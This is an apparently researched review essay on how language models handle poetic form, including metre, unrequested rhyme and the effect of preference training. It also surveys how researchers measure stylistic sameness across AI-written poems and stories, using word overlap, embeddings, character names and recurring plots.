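An attempt to teach GPT-4 formal verse in Hebrew comes closer to showing that the model cannot write it. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) ran a seven-month poetry workshop with the model. In each session they introduced a principle of poetry, had the model draft poems that followed it, criticised the drafts and asked for revisions. The model then summarised the principle for use in later sessions. They taught it only through prompts, with no further training.

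The model learned to write coherent free verse in the manner of contemporary Hebrew poets, but the workshop failed to teach it consistent end rhyme and metre like those of the classic poets Haim Nahman Bialik and Nathan Alterman. Fifty humanities students and graduates later read some of its poems alongside poems by established writers. They took the human poems for human work 54% of the time and the model's poems 52% of the time. Because the model's poems were in free verse, these readers could not see that it had not mastered traditional form. A commercial publisher released a book of the model's verse.

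Tohar and colleagues suggest that rhyme requires planning ahead, while a language model only predicts the next word. They did not test this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also predicted the next word when writing in English and rhymed about two-thirds of its lines. Its training data may have contained much less rhymed verse in Hebrew. Hebrew writing also normally leaves out most vowels, so the text gives fewer clues to rhyme and stress. These teachers failed to get regular verse from the model in seven months of prompting, but another method might have worked.

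Familiarity may also explain why models succeed with some forms in English. In *TrochAIc*, a study of metre, the Yale literary scholar Glaser (2025) states that models now reliably write haiku in 5, 7 and 5 syllables but can't be relied on for an invented form with 6, 8 and 6. He gives no success rates. If he is right, the models have absorbed a pattern from the many haiku online rather than learned to count syllables in general.

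### Metre that is too regular

A model can also fail at metre by being too regular. Human poets rarely stress every second syllable of an iambic line. According to figures Glaser takes from the metrist Marina Tarlinskaja, Shakespeare stressed about 71% of the second, fourth, sixth and eighth syllables in his pentameter, and Alexander Pope, an unusually regular poet, stressed about 84%. In ten-syllable runs of ordinary prose, about 41% of those positions are stressed.

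Glaser used a program that marks stresses to compare GPT-4o's pentameter with more than 100,000 lines of eighteenth-century verse. Three unstressed syllables in a row occurred in 41% of the human lines and only 5% of GPT-4o's blank verse lines. Human poets also often reverse a foot, usually the first, which produces a stressed syllable, two unstressed ones and another stress. This pattern occurs in about 30% of eighteenth-century blank verse lines. When Glaser asked GPT-4o for this kind of variation, it used the pattern less often.

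A checker that only rewarded alternating stresses would score GPT-4o's lines above Shakespeare's. So a high score for metre might mean that the model's pentameter is either good or monotonous.

A small amount of fine-tuning can make the rhythm of a model's verse less rigid. Glaser fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 1,000 pairs of consecutive lines from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. The tuned model let sentences run past the ends of lines and varied where the pauses fell, while keeping to ten syllables per line. The untuned model, instructed only to write as Milton, ended every line with a pause and tended to pause within lines after the fourth syllable. The tuned model had learned only from text, so it didn't need information about sound to write more varied lines.

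Models also have trouble identifying the metre of verse they didn't write. Glaser gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a worked example and asked it to mark the metre of Shakespeare's Sonnet 129. Its scansion differed from his corrected, computer-aided version in eight of the fourteen lines. In two of the eight, the first and the last, Claude gave the standard ten-syllable pattern, which is defensible if one runs "The expense" together or says "heaven" as one syllable. The other six look like real mistakes. For example, Claude marked "Mad in pursuit and in possession so" as trochaic (stressed then unstressed) throughout, although only its first foot is reversed. The test covered only one poem and one prompt, but the result makes it less surprising that the language models that judged imitations of Tang poetry overlooked broken rules of sound.

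### Measurements of newer models

Few published measurements show how well models from 2025 or later keep to English sonnets, limericks or haiku. Matthews and Hamilton's collection of about a million poems covers 15 forms, but they did not measure adherence. Both of the haiku they print as samples have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, including one by Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, but two samples are too few to judge the rest. Some models in the collection may handle syllables badly. GPT-OSS 20B sometimes put hyphens into words, apparently to mark the structure of the verse, and wrote "fle-eting", which splits a single vowel.

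*HaikuS2S* (2026) describes a system that answers users in spoken English haiku. The prompt spells out the 5-7-5 pattern, but the designers evidently did not trust the prompt alone, because a program also counts the vowel sounds in each line and makes the model try again until the count is right.

Oddi and colleagues found that models differed substantially in how often their Japanese haiku had both the right pattern and a suitable seasonal word. The models saw six examples and wrote one line at a time, which made the task easier. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, improved adherence, but the models then often reused words and phrases from the examples. A haiku copied from the prompt would pass every formal check, so adherence and variety need separate measurements.

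The recent evidence on Chinese is broader. A *ci* is a lyric written to one of many traditional tune patterns, each with fixed line lengths, rhymes and syllable tones. *CCiV* (2026) tested 17 models on 30 of these patterns and found that they still had trouble with the tones and with the accepted variants of each pattern. *PoeTone* (2025) reports that commercial models such as GPT-4o kept to the patterns much better than open ones. Models that reasoned before writing often stated the rules correctly and then broke them in the poem. The study tentatively attributes this to their longer output.

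*Poller* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 struggled to produce poems with a set number of lines, stanzas and syllables, and did worst on syllables. Models since then seem to have improved fastest on rules visible on the page, but the studies use different languages, models and scoring rules, so their results don't establish a trend.

### What approval might add

Preference training could affect some rules of form more than others. Raters may notice a wrong number of lines or a missing rhyme more readily than faulty metre, and so may reward correct line counts and rhymes more strongly.

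Suppose two limericks are equally good except that one breaks a rule. Raters who notice the fault choose the correct limerick, and the rest choose at random. If 80% notice a wrong number of lines, the correct limerick wins 90% of the comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a reward gap of 2.2 points. If only 10% notice a faulty metre, the correct limerick wins 55%, a gap of 0.2 points. The reward for the right number of lines would then be about eleven times the reward for the right metre.

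This alone would not leave the metre uncorrected. With β at 0.1, ideal training on a gap of 0.2 points would still multiply the odds of writing the limerick with correct metre, relative to the faulty one, by about 7. The hypothesis therefore also assumes that the reward model misses the raters' faint preference. Claude's attempt to scan Shakespeare makes this plausible, though Claude was not acting as a reward model.

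Studies of Chinese lyrics offer indirect evidence about raters. In *PoeTone*, Qwen3-32B followed the patterns best of the open models but ranked among the lowest for poetic quality and in human judgement. The judges knew the conventions of the form well but were not literary experts. *CCiV* likewise found only a weak link between formal correctness and artistic quality. The judges may not have noticed the rules or cared about them, or strict adherence may have made the poems less expressive, as *PoeTone* suggests. The *PoeTone* judges also saw only five poems per model, which the researchers had picked partly for their good form, so there may have been few formal faults to notice.

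Raters' preferences could also have encouraged models to write several limericks in a row. Human and model raters often favour longer answers, so a model trained on their choices might learn to write five limericks when the user wanted one. But GPT-4 did not usually pad its sonnets in this way, so a general preference for length would have to affect mainly very short forms.

Models may do better on line counts than on metre for a simpler reason than rater preference. Line breaks appear directly in the text, rhyme depends mainly on the ends of lines, and metre involves every syllable, so models might learn the rules in that order even if no rater ever compared two poems. Walsh and colleagues, Glaser, and Matthews and Hamilton tested models after post-training but didn't compare the same model before and after its preference stage, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

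The refrains of a villanelle might help show whether difficulty or raters' attention matters more in determining which rules a model follows. Copying an earlier line is easy for a model, but a rater who doesn't know the form may not notice that a refrain is missing. If difficulty matters more, a model should handle refrains well even before preference training. If raters' attention matters more, preference training should improve line counts and rhymes but do little for refrains, or even make them rarer if raters find the repetition dull.

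## Rhyme and regular stanzas where none were asked for

A model can also use a form that the user didn't ask for. Suppose a user asks for a poem about a baker and gets five quatrains rhyming AABB. This is an acceptable answer because the user left the form open. But if almost everyone who asks for a poem gets rhymed quatrains, the model has a default form. If the user asks for a poem that doesn't rhyme and gets the same quatrains, the model has failed to follow the instruction.

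A lack of skill explains unwanted rhyme less well than it explains a bad limerick, although a model might fail to detect that its lines rhyme.

### Fifteen thousand poems

In *Cultural Collapse* (2025), Ryan Heuser, a digital humanities researcher at Cambridge, measured how often this happens. Heuser gave 22 prompts to nine models: two versions of ChatGPT, three versions of Claude, Gemini Pro, DeepSeek, Llama 3.1 and OLMo2. Eight prompts called for rhyme, such as "Write a poem in heroic couplets". Eight called for unrhymed verse, and six, such as "Write a short poem", didn't mention rhyme. The models produced 15,018 poems.

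Heuser used a program to compare the sounds at the ends of lines within each stanza, and counted a poem as rhymed if at least four lines in ten rhymed exactly. He checked this method on 1,000 published poems that people had already classified. Of the poems it marked as rhymed, 88% were rhymed (precision), and it found 90% of all the rhymed poems (recall).

When the prompt didn't mention rhyme, 95% of the poems rhymed on average, and no model fell below 93%. When the prompt called for unrhymed verse, 53% still rhymed. For comparison, Heuser ran the same program on 1,000 poems per half-century by poets born between 1600 and 2000. The share that rhymed stayed between 84% and 91% for three centuries, then fell to 70% in the late nineteenth century, 14% in the early twentieth and 4% among postwar poets.

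Two of the six open prompts asked for four-line stanzas or groups of two lines, which may have encouraged rhyme. But even if every poem written for those two prompts rhymed, about 92% of the poems for the other four must have rhymed too, assuming equal numbers of poems per prompt. The program's errors can't account for the 53% either. If half of the test poems rhymed, its precision and recall imply that it wrongly marks about 12% of unrhymed poems as rhymed. That rate must be even lower for postwar poetry, since the program marked only 4% of those poems as rhymed.

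Heuser calls this persistence "formal stuckness" and describes models as gradually returning to rhyme. However, he classifies whole poems, so his percentages don't show whether a poem rhymes from the first stanza or starts rhyming later.

### Completing other people's poems

The word "rhyme" in a prompt might itself encourage rhyming, so Heuser ran a second experiment. He gave models the first five lines of a published poem and its total number of lines, and told them to complete it from memory if they knew it and otherwise to imitate its style and theme. After removing completions that resembled the original, he had 8,571 completions of 5,823 poems.

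The models rhymed less when completing modern poems than when completing older ones, so the opening lines influenced them. They still rhymed more than postwar poets did. Heuser reports the excess as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values. By convention, a value above 0.8 is large.

| Models | Rhymed when asked for unrhymed verse | Excess rhyme when completing postwar poems (Cohen's d) |
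|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 88% | Not given |
| OLMo2 | 83% | 0.84 |
| Claude | 50% | 1.46 |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 31% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 25% | 0.98 |

Models that followed instructions did not always follow examples well. Llama 3.1 was the best at writing unrhymed verse when the prompt called for it, but it added a lot of rhyme when it had to infer the style from five example lines.

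### Is the training text full of rhyme?

Models might rhyme simply because most of the poetry they learned from does. To test this, Heuser divided published poems into those that appeared to be in a model's training data and those that did not. He searched OLMo2's published training text for lines from the poems, and tested whether closed models could recite the poems. The poems that appeared to be in the training data were not noticeably more likely to rhyme than the others.

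This shows that the training data did not favour rhymed poems over unrhymed ones from the same collections, but most poems in the training data could still be rhymed. If 70% of the poems he found and 70% of the others rhymed, the check would show no difference, yet the model would have learned mainly from rhymed verse.

The check also covers only published poetry. The digital culture scholar Jill Walker Rettberg blogged about a 2026 reading group on Heuser's related article, *Generative Aesthetics*. One member, the fan fiction scholar Marianne Gunderson, pointed out that the web contains masses of amateur poems, which may rhyme far more often than literary ones. Heuser had argued in the article that the training data should make rhyme less common, since 84% of it came from the web and only 0.16% from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books. Without a count of the amateur poems,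 it is hard to say who is right.

### Llama before and after post-training

Heuser's most useful evidence on the cause comes from comparing the base model of Llama 3.1 with the instruction-tuned model that Meta made from it. Both learned from the same web text, including whatever amateur verse it contained. When they completed postwar poems, the tuned model rhymed about 60% of the time and the base model about 10%.

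The base model's result suggests that training on web text alone does not make a model rhyme after an unrhymed opening. But it doesn't show what the base model would write without an opening, and Heuser did not report base-model results for the experiment in which 95% of the poems rhymed.

Heuser calls instruction tuning one contributing mechanism. His comparison is limited evidence that raters like rhyme and that training on their choices taught the model to supply it, because it uses only one pair of models and the two versions may not have been doing the same task. His prompt was an instruction, which a base model may treat as the start of a web page and continue with commentary or prose. The program would count that as unrhymed. Heuser describes no separate prompt for the base model and no check that it had written verse. The base model also rhymed less than the tuned one when completing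 older poems, most of which rhymed, as one would expect if it often failed at the task.

The base model's 10% may therefore be too low, but this problem doesn't explain the tuned model's 60%. If post-training had only made Llama better at imitating the opening lines, the tuned model should have rhymed about as rarely as postwar poets do. Something in its post-training probably encouraged rhyme.

### What Meta's post-training included

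Heuser describes the tuned model as trained through RLHF, which is correct but incomplete. Meta's public description of one of the models, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists both SFT and RLHF. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the family, gives the details.

Human annotators compared pairs of answers, recorded how strongly they preferred one, and sometimes edited the one they preferred. Meta trained a reward model on these choices. The latest version of Llama then wrote several answers to each prompt, typically 10 to 30, and the reward model picked the best. Meta used these picks for SFT, along with synthetic examples for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data. It then ran DPO on the annotators' choices, with β set to 0.1. Meta repeated this cycle six times. It also tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, but found that DPO needed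 less computing power and worked better.

Llama 3.1 learned from human feedback mainly through SFT and DPO, not RLHF in the strict sense. The SFT stage also reflected raters' preferences, because a reward model had selected many of the examples. If 10% of draft poems rhymed and the reward model always ranked a rhymed draft first, choosing the best of 10 drafts per prompt would produce a set in which 65% of the poems rhymed. Choosing the best of 30 would raise that to 96%. The actual reward model may have had no such preference, but the example shows that raters' tastes could be responsible for the extra rhyme even if all of it appeared during SFT.

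Meta's team did correct some habits of style. It removed examples with too many emojis or exclamation marks, and it limited phrases such as "I'm sorry". Rhyme is not among the habits the paper gives as examples.

### Rhyme as the sign of a poem

A model may rhyme because rhyme is the easiest way to make a text recognisable as a poem, whereas a short passage of free verse can look like prose with line breaks. Glaser argues that the public identifies poetry with rhyming quatrains and that models have learned this idea. He blames a combination of copyright, literary history, what libraries have digitised and the tasks that developers choose for training. Copyright could matter because old rhymed verse is out of copyright, while much modern free verse is still protected.

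Models also apply familiar rhyme schemes to poems they read. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) tested how well language models find rhymes in existing poems in seven languages. In one ballad only alternate lines rhymed, but a model treated the stanzas as couplets and paired "freak" with "poem". The models were less accurate than a specialised rhyme-finding program in every language. A model that recognises rhyme this poorly might also miss rhymes in its own supposedly unrhymed poem.

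If models rhyme to make a text look like a poem, they should rhyme less when the prompt already contains verse. Heuser's results fit this explanation. Llama 3.1 rhymed at least 93% of the time when given only a general request, but about 60% of the time when given five lines of a postwar poem to continue. However, the model may also have rhymed less because it was imitating the style of those lines.

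Whether a model rhymes by default may also depend on the language. Tohar and colleagues got coherent free verse from GPT-4 in Hebrew but could not teach it to rhyme consistently. Evidently, a model that associates poetry with rhyme still won't rhyme reliably if it can't find rhyming words.

### Do raters like rhyme?

Even a weak preference for rhyme among raters could produce a large effect. Going from 10% rhymed completions to 60% multiplies the odds of rhyme by 13.5. With β at 0.1, as in Meta's DPO stage, the formula for the ideally trained model gives a required reward gap of only 0.26 points, which means raters would choose the rhymed poem about 56% of the time. This calculation is only a rough illustration, because it treats the base model as the starting point for DPO, although SFT came between them, and assumes that training reached its optimum.

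Indirect evidence suggests that raters may prefer rhyme. Porter and Machery's participants preferred ChatGPT's poems, most of them in quatrains, but those poems were also easier to understand, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of rhyme. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had people judge a small contest between poems by the Llama 3.1 base model and poems by several tuned versions of it. The base model's poems were the most original, and tuning seemed to make poems more pleasant but less original. Readers may find rhyme pleasant, but unrhymed poems can be pleasant too, so this result doesn't show that readers prefer rhyme.

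Preferring rhyme is often reasonable. A rater comparing two birthday poems may choose the rhymed one because people expect birthday verses to rhyme. Raters probably saw many more such requests than requests to continue a postwar poem. If their choices caused the rhyme in Heuser's completions, the model applied a reasonable preference to poems it didn't suit.

Rettberg writes that she can't immediately think of a good method for studying how annotators' work affects rhyme and metre. A developer with access to the preference data could start by finding pairs of poems in which only one rhymed and counting how often raters chose the rhymed one. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for jargon and lists in answers to general questions. The developer would still need to allow for differences in quality, because the rhymed poem might also be the better one.

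### Imitating example poems

SFT could create the same default without any preference comparisons. If nearly every example answer to "write a poem" rhymes, the model learns to answer with rhyme. The training data may also contain no examples of a user asking for free verse and getting it.

Glaser uses the training set for CoPoet, a system for writing poetry with a human partner, to show how narrow such examples can be. In one task, the system must write a "poetic sentence" whose last word rhymes with "raise", and the example answer is a line by T. S. Eliot that ends in "phrase". In other tasks, it must write haiku or metaphors. Glaser notes that the set leaves out metre, near-rhyme, and stanzas longer than a couplet. He takes it as an indication of how developers train chatbots, but does not claim that the large commercial models were trained on it.

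Models can also pick up the habit of rhyming from one another. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that preference training makes models refuse to write unrhymed poetry or steer it towards rhyme. It adds that models without RLHF pick up the same habits because so many developers use ChatGPT to write and rate their training data. The essay's summary offers no experiment to support this, but ChatGPT's influence on training data could explain why models from different companies default to rhyme.

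The copying could happen through web text or SFT examples. Llama 3.1's web text runs to December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, so the base model may well have been trained on ChatGPT's verse. But the base model seldom rhymed when completing postwar poems, so SFT examples seem the more likely route. Its low rate of rhyme may partly reflect failed completions, though.

Researchers could more easily separate rater preference from imitation by testing a model after each stage of training. If imitation is the cause, rhyme should become much more common during supervised fine-tuning on example poems that no rater or reward model selected. If raters' preferences are the cause, it should become more common when training begins to use their choices.

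### Trouble with "not"

A model told not to rhyme might do so anyway because the prompt contains the word "rhyme". Four of Heuser's eight prompts for unrhymed verse contain the phrase "does NOT rhyme", and a fifth asks for an "unrhymed" poem. The other three ask for free verse, blank verse or a poem in the style of Walt Whitman, without mentioning rhyme.

Confusion over "not" doesn't fully explain the rhyming, because models also rhymed in response to these three prompts. Every model except ChatGPT tended to rhyme when asked for blank verse, and ChatGPT had more trouble with the Whitman prompt. Heuser suggests that the other models were less familiar with blank verse. Confusion over "not" also can't explain the rhyme in the completions, because that prompt neither mentioned rhyme nor forbade anything.

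Misread negation may still explain some of the poems that rhymed when the prompt said not to, but it doesn't explain why 95% of poems rhymed when the prompt left the choice open.

### Ideal or average?

Heuser sees unwanted rhyme as part of a broader tendency he calls "idealisation". In his view, models favour "satisfaction over frustration, regularity over variation, and conformity over contradiction". They therefore produce verse more regular than that of any historical period.

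Heuser compares the idealised verse to what he sees as an idealised past in publishing records that models invented. He asked 12 models to act as editors at Random House whose records had been lost, and to list the authors they had published in a given year, with each author's race. About half of the listed authors were white, compared with 90–95% in the real records for 1950 to 2000.

A single term can describe what the two results have in common, but it doesn't explain them, and they may have different causes. The prompt about authors offered three categories, "White, Black, Person of Color", which may have encouraged a more even mix. Developers also train models to avoid racial bias, which has no obvious connection with rhyme. The lists move the past closer to present-day values, whereas the poems return to an old convention.

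Rettberg at first objected to the term for a different reason. She had described AI as "normalising", or pulling everything towards the average, and an ideal is not an average. The reading group's discussion changed her mind. She now thinks "normalisation" suits a base model, which learns what is typical of the texts that people call poems. A tuned model also learns which of its poems people approved of, and in Rettberg's summary the model idealises this learned reception rather than the training data.

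This explanation fits the numbers better than averaging does, because a model that averaged four centuries of poetry would not rhyme more often than poets did in any of those centuries. But Rettberg's account assumes that approval caused the change, which the Llama comparison can't show. She describes the annotators as stressed, underpaid non-experts who want to finish the job, but gives no evidence about how annotators judged poems for Llama or any other model.

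### Do newer models still do this?

By late 2026, developers had replaced all the models Heuser tested, and there is little published evidence on whether the successors still rhyme by default. Among the older models, the rate of disobedience ranged from 25% to 88%, so a result for one developer's new model would be weak evidence about another's.

Matthews and Hamilton's large collection of AI-generated poems, which includes poems from models released in 2025, offered the best opportunity to measure how often models rhyme by default. The prompts in its "poem" category were meant to request a poem without specifying any form. That category should contain roughly 75,000 poems, but Matthews and Hamilton did not report how many rhymed. They published their prompts but withheld the poems to prevent misuse, so other researchers would have to generate new ones to find out.

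## How sameness of style is measured and how large it is

Unrequested rhyme is only one of the habits that make AI writing feel alike. If someone asks a model ten times for a limerick about a baker, and eight of the limericks end with a pun on "dough", the model is repeating itself on one prompt. If it also uses the word "light" in its sonnets about war and its haiku about prison, it is repeating itself across prompts. If models from three companies all make the dough pun, different models are converging on the same answer.

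Researchers have to measure these kinds of sameness separately, because a remedy for one may not affect the others. A user who asks for ten limericks with ten different jokes may get them and still find the word "light" in all ten. Switching to another company's model avoids words that only the first model overuses, but not a pun that both overuse.

### Shared words

The simplest measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two texts together:

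J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

This measure is 0 for two texts with no words in common and 1 for two texts with the same vocabulary. Matthews and Hamilton applied it to their collection of 1.13 million poems, leaving out function words such as "the" and "in".

Two models from different companies each wrote a haiku about prison for the same prompt. OLMo 3.1 32B wrote "Cold stone walls confine / Years stretch thin in silent cells / Hope whispers softly". Llama 3.2 3B wrote "Cold steel walls confine / Shadows dance upon the floor / Freedom's distant dream".

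| Where the word appears | Content words | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Both haiku | cold, walls, confine | 3 |
| OLMo's only | stone, years, stretch, thin, silent, cells, hope, whispers, softly | 9 |
| Llama's only | steel, shadows, dance, floor, freedom's, distant, dream | 7 |

The haiku share 3 of 19 distinct words, so their similarity is 0.158. The study's average for haiku is almost the same, 0.159, but that is for poems by the same model, and these two are by different models. Two haiku with this score can have nearly identical first lines and share no content words after that. A weakness of the measure is that it treats "stone" and "steel" as unrelated even though they have the same function in the line.

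To build the collection, Matthews and Hamilton combined 15 forms with 248 subjects. Nineteen models each wrote a prompt for every combination, and the 16 models under study answered all the prompts. The researchers then compared the poems each model wrote for the same form and subject. Because the prompts for a combination differ in wording, the scores measure repetition in answers to nearly the same request.

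Haiku were the most alike. Couplets were the least alike, with an average similarity of 0.082, and the other forms averaged between 0.10 and 0.136. If two poems have the same number of content words, a similarity of J means that each shares 2J / (1 + J) of its content words with the other. Two typical haiku by one model therefore share about 27% of their content words, and two typical couplets share about 15%. Average similarity by model ranged from 0.096 for OLMo 3.1 32B to 0.148 for two small Qwen3 models.

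Poems by the same model shared more words than poems drawn at random from the whole collection. A shared subject could explain this, since any two poems about prison are likely to mention walls. But each model's poems also shared more words than poems of the same form and subject by randomly chosen models, so each model tends to reuse certain words. The study had no human poems written to the same prompts, so its scores can't show whether people's poems would overlap less.

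### Favourite words and rhymes

To find habits that persist across prompts, Matthews and Hamilton counted how many of each model's poems contained each word. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the smallest Ministral 3 model used it in 65%. The Ministral 3 family also opened 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush". The instructions for writing the prompts did not mention titles, but the models often added them, and eleven models together wrote 1,219 poems called "The Weight of Light".

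Such habits can also be described by concentration, the share of all uses that the most common items account for. The top 1% of rhyming pairs supplied about 30% to 50% of each model's rhymes, but only 11.9% of the rhymes in a sample of 1,442 human poems from the Poetry Foundation. The top 1% of content words accounted for 46.3% to 61.5% of content-word uses in the models' poems and 24.9% in the human ones.

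Sample size may explain part of this gap. Each model wrote far more poems than the human sample contains, and the top 1% of a longer list of rhymes includes more rhymes. Suppose a writer's rhymes follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If the sample contains 1,000 different rhymes, the top 1% accounts for 39% of uses. If it contains 10,000, the top 1% accounts for 53%, even though the writer's habits are the same. The human poems also covered a different mix of forms and subjects, and editors had selected them for publication. A fairer test would draw 1,442 poems from each model with matching forms and subjects.

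Matthews and Hamilton tested no base models, so their figures don't show how much of the repetition came from post-training. They also did not check adherence to form, so they can't say whether the more repetitive models follow the rules of verse better or worse.

### Character names

Character names are convenient for measuring repetition in fiction because a program can count them and a writer can usually choose them freely. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, with most stories built around five pictograms. They measured the collision probability, which is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name.

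When the prompt gave no instructions about names, this probability averaged 7.3%. Picking evenly among 14 names would produce the same figure. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached 18.8%, equivalent to about five names, while GPT-5.4 Nano had 3.8%, equivalent to about 26. On average, a model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its characters.

These favourites are far more common in the stories than popular names are in real life. Leo was the top name in both the French stories and the French birth register, but 16.6% of the characters had it, compared with 0.7% of the babies. Novelists don't choose names in proportion to births, so the register is only a rough guide to names in human fiction. The favourites also changed with the language. Between pairs of languages, the lists of the 50 most common names had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.094, or about nine shared names.

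Names can identify a model's family and version. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models to invent experts and write their biographies. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the expert Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez about two-thirds of the time, but the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it only about 6% of the time. OpenAI's models favoured Elara Voss, but in at most 23% of answers. With only 30 prompts for each version, these percentages are rough, but the difference between 93% and 6% is far too large to be chance.

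### Similar meanings

Word counts miss paraphrase. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow downstream" express much the same idea, but their Jaccard similarity is zero. Researchers therefore also use embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

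where a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of their products entry by entry, and ‖a‖ is the length of a as an arrow in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to answers from 25 models. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests, based on real conversations with chatbots, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Different models sometimes used identical wording. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, for example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

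For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They caution that this is not a matched baseline. The contrast exaggerates the sameness, because two answers to the same request share a subject, a language and usually a length and tone, even when their ideas differ.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison using responses that Jiang's team shared with them. They paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they sorted the ideas, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs. So answers resemble each other more than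 the shared prompt requires, but the share of pairs above 0.8 is about two to three times as large, a much smaller difference than the contrast with random pairs implies.

The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time and plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map, they saw two main regions, one for "time is a river" and a smaller one for "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had a language model list what each one compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In the data from Jiang's team, the river's share was 90.2% and the weaver's 3.3%. The river dominates, and many rare metaphors make up the rest. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve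 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

An average similarity score can't reveal this pattern. Suppose two metaphors with the same idea score 0.85 and two with different ideas score 0.70. If 80% of answers use the river and the rest each use a different idea, 64% of pairs share an idea and the average is about 0.80. A model that varied its wording a little more could get the same average without ever using an idea other than the river.

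Neither team measured how people answer the same prompts. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human answers may also be similar. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The right human comparison also depends on the question. One metaphor from each of fifty people would be the natural comparison for a model that serves millions of users, while fifty metaphors from one person would help show whether a model repeats itself more than an individual writer does.

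In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests. The models' answers were much more similar to those of other models than people's answers were to one another, even after controlling for the structure of the responses. This supports the claim that models converge, though creativity tests call for a different kind of writing than a poem or a story.

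Embedding studies also show that a remedy can reduce one kind of sameness much more than another. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, then measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent ways in which a set of answers varies. Effective rank rose by 66% within each model but by only 26% across the models' average answers. One method that Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested removed more than 90% of the repetition in names, but the stories remained almost as similar in content, with the average similarity of their embeddings falling by only 0.013.

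### Recurring plots

Two stories can also repeat the same event in different words and with different characters. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the first part of a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled that ending. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

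To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues took 50 stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts and 50 plot summaries of television episodes, and had GPT-4 and Llama 3 write versions from the same starting points. They cut every story into short segments. At each break, a model wrote 20 alternative continuations, and GPT-4 judged which of them contained an event like the one in a later segment of the story. The echo rate is the share of the 20 that did. A segment's uniqueness score is a weighted average of −log(echo rate), with more weight on echoes that appear when the model has read little of the story.

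The stories by people scored much higher than those by the models, but two features of the method inflate the gap. First, one echo in 20 continuations adds 3.0 to the score, while no echoes adds 13.8, the value for an echo rate of one in a million. Twenty continuations are too few to show that an echo is that rare. Second, the test compared people's stories with continuations by models, not by other people, and many human writers might also have sent Kafka's man to the left.

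A further test by Xu and colleagues weakens the second objection. They scored 40 of Llama 3's stories against continuations by GPT-4. If a story looked unique only because a different writer had produced the continuations, Llama 3's stories should have scored nearly as high as the human ones. Their scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit stories, while the gap between human and Llama 3 stories was more than 6 points. GPT-4 and Llama 3 therefore shared many plot ideas that the human writers did not use.

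Xu and colleagues also tested how well different measures agree with people about whether two plot segments match. GPT-4's judgments had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the average of four human judges. Embedding similarity reached 0.50, and three measures based on repeated wording reached between 0.07 and 0.33. The test used only 20 pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results suggest that measures of repeated wording are poor at finding recurring plots.

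### Do models converge, or does each have its own habits?

Matthews and Hamilton conclude that all the models they tested collapse, but in different ways. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Jiang and colleagues instead stress convergence between models. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) also stress convergence. They found at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse" and "Elias", in 88.3% of 20,000 stories by models from four companies and institutes.

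The choice of measure explains much of this disagreement. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models (2025)* describes a classifier that identified which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The chatbots' texts could still have very similar embeddings, because an embedding mostly reflects the subject and main idea, while a classifier can use any difference, however trivial. If two models both compared time to a river, but one always began with "Imagine" and the other with "Time is", a classifier could tell their answers apart perfectly even though they meant nearly the same thing.

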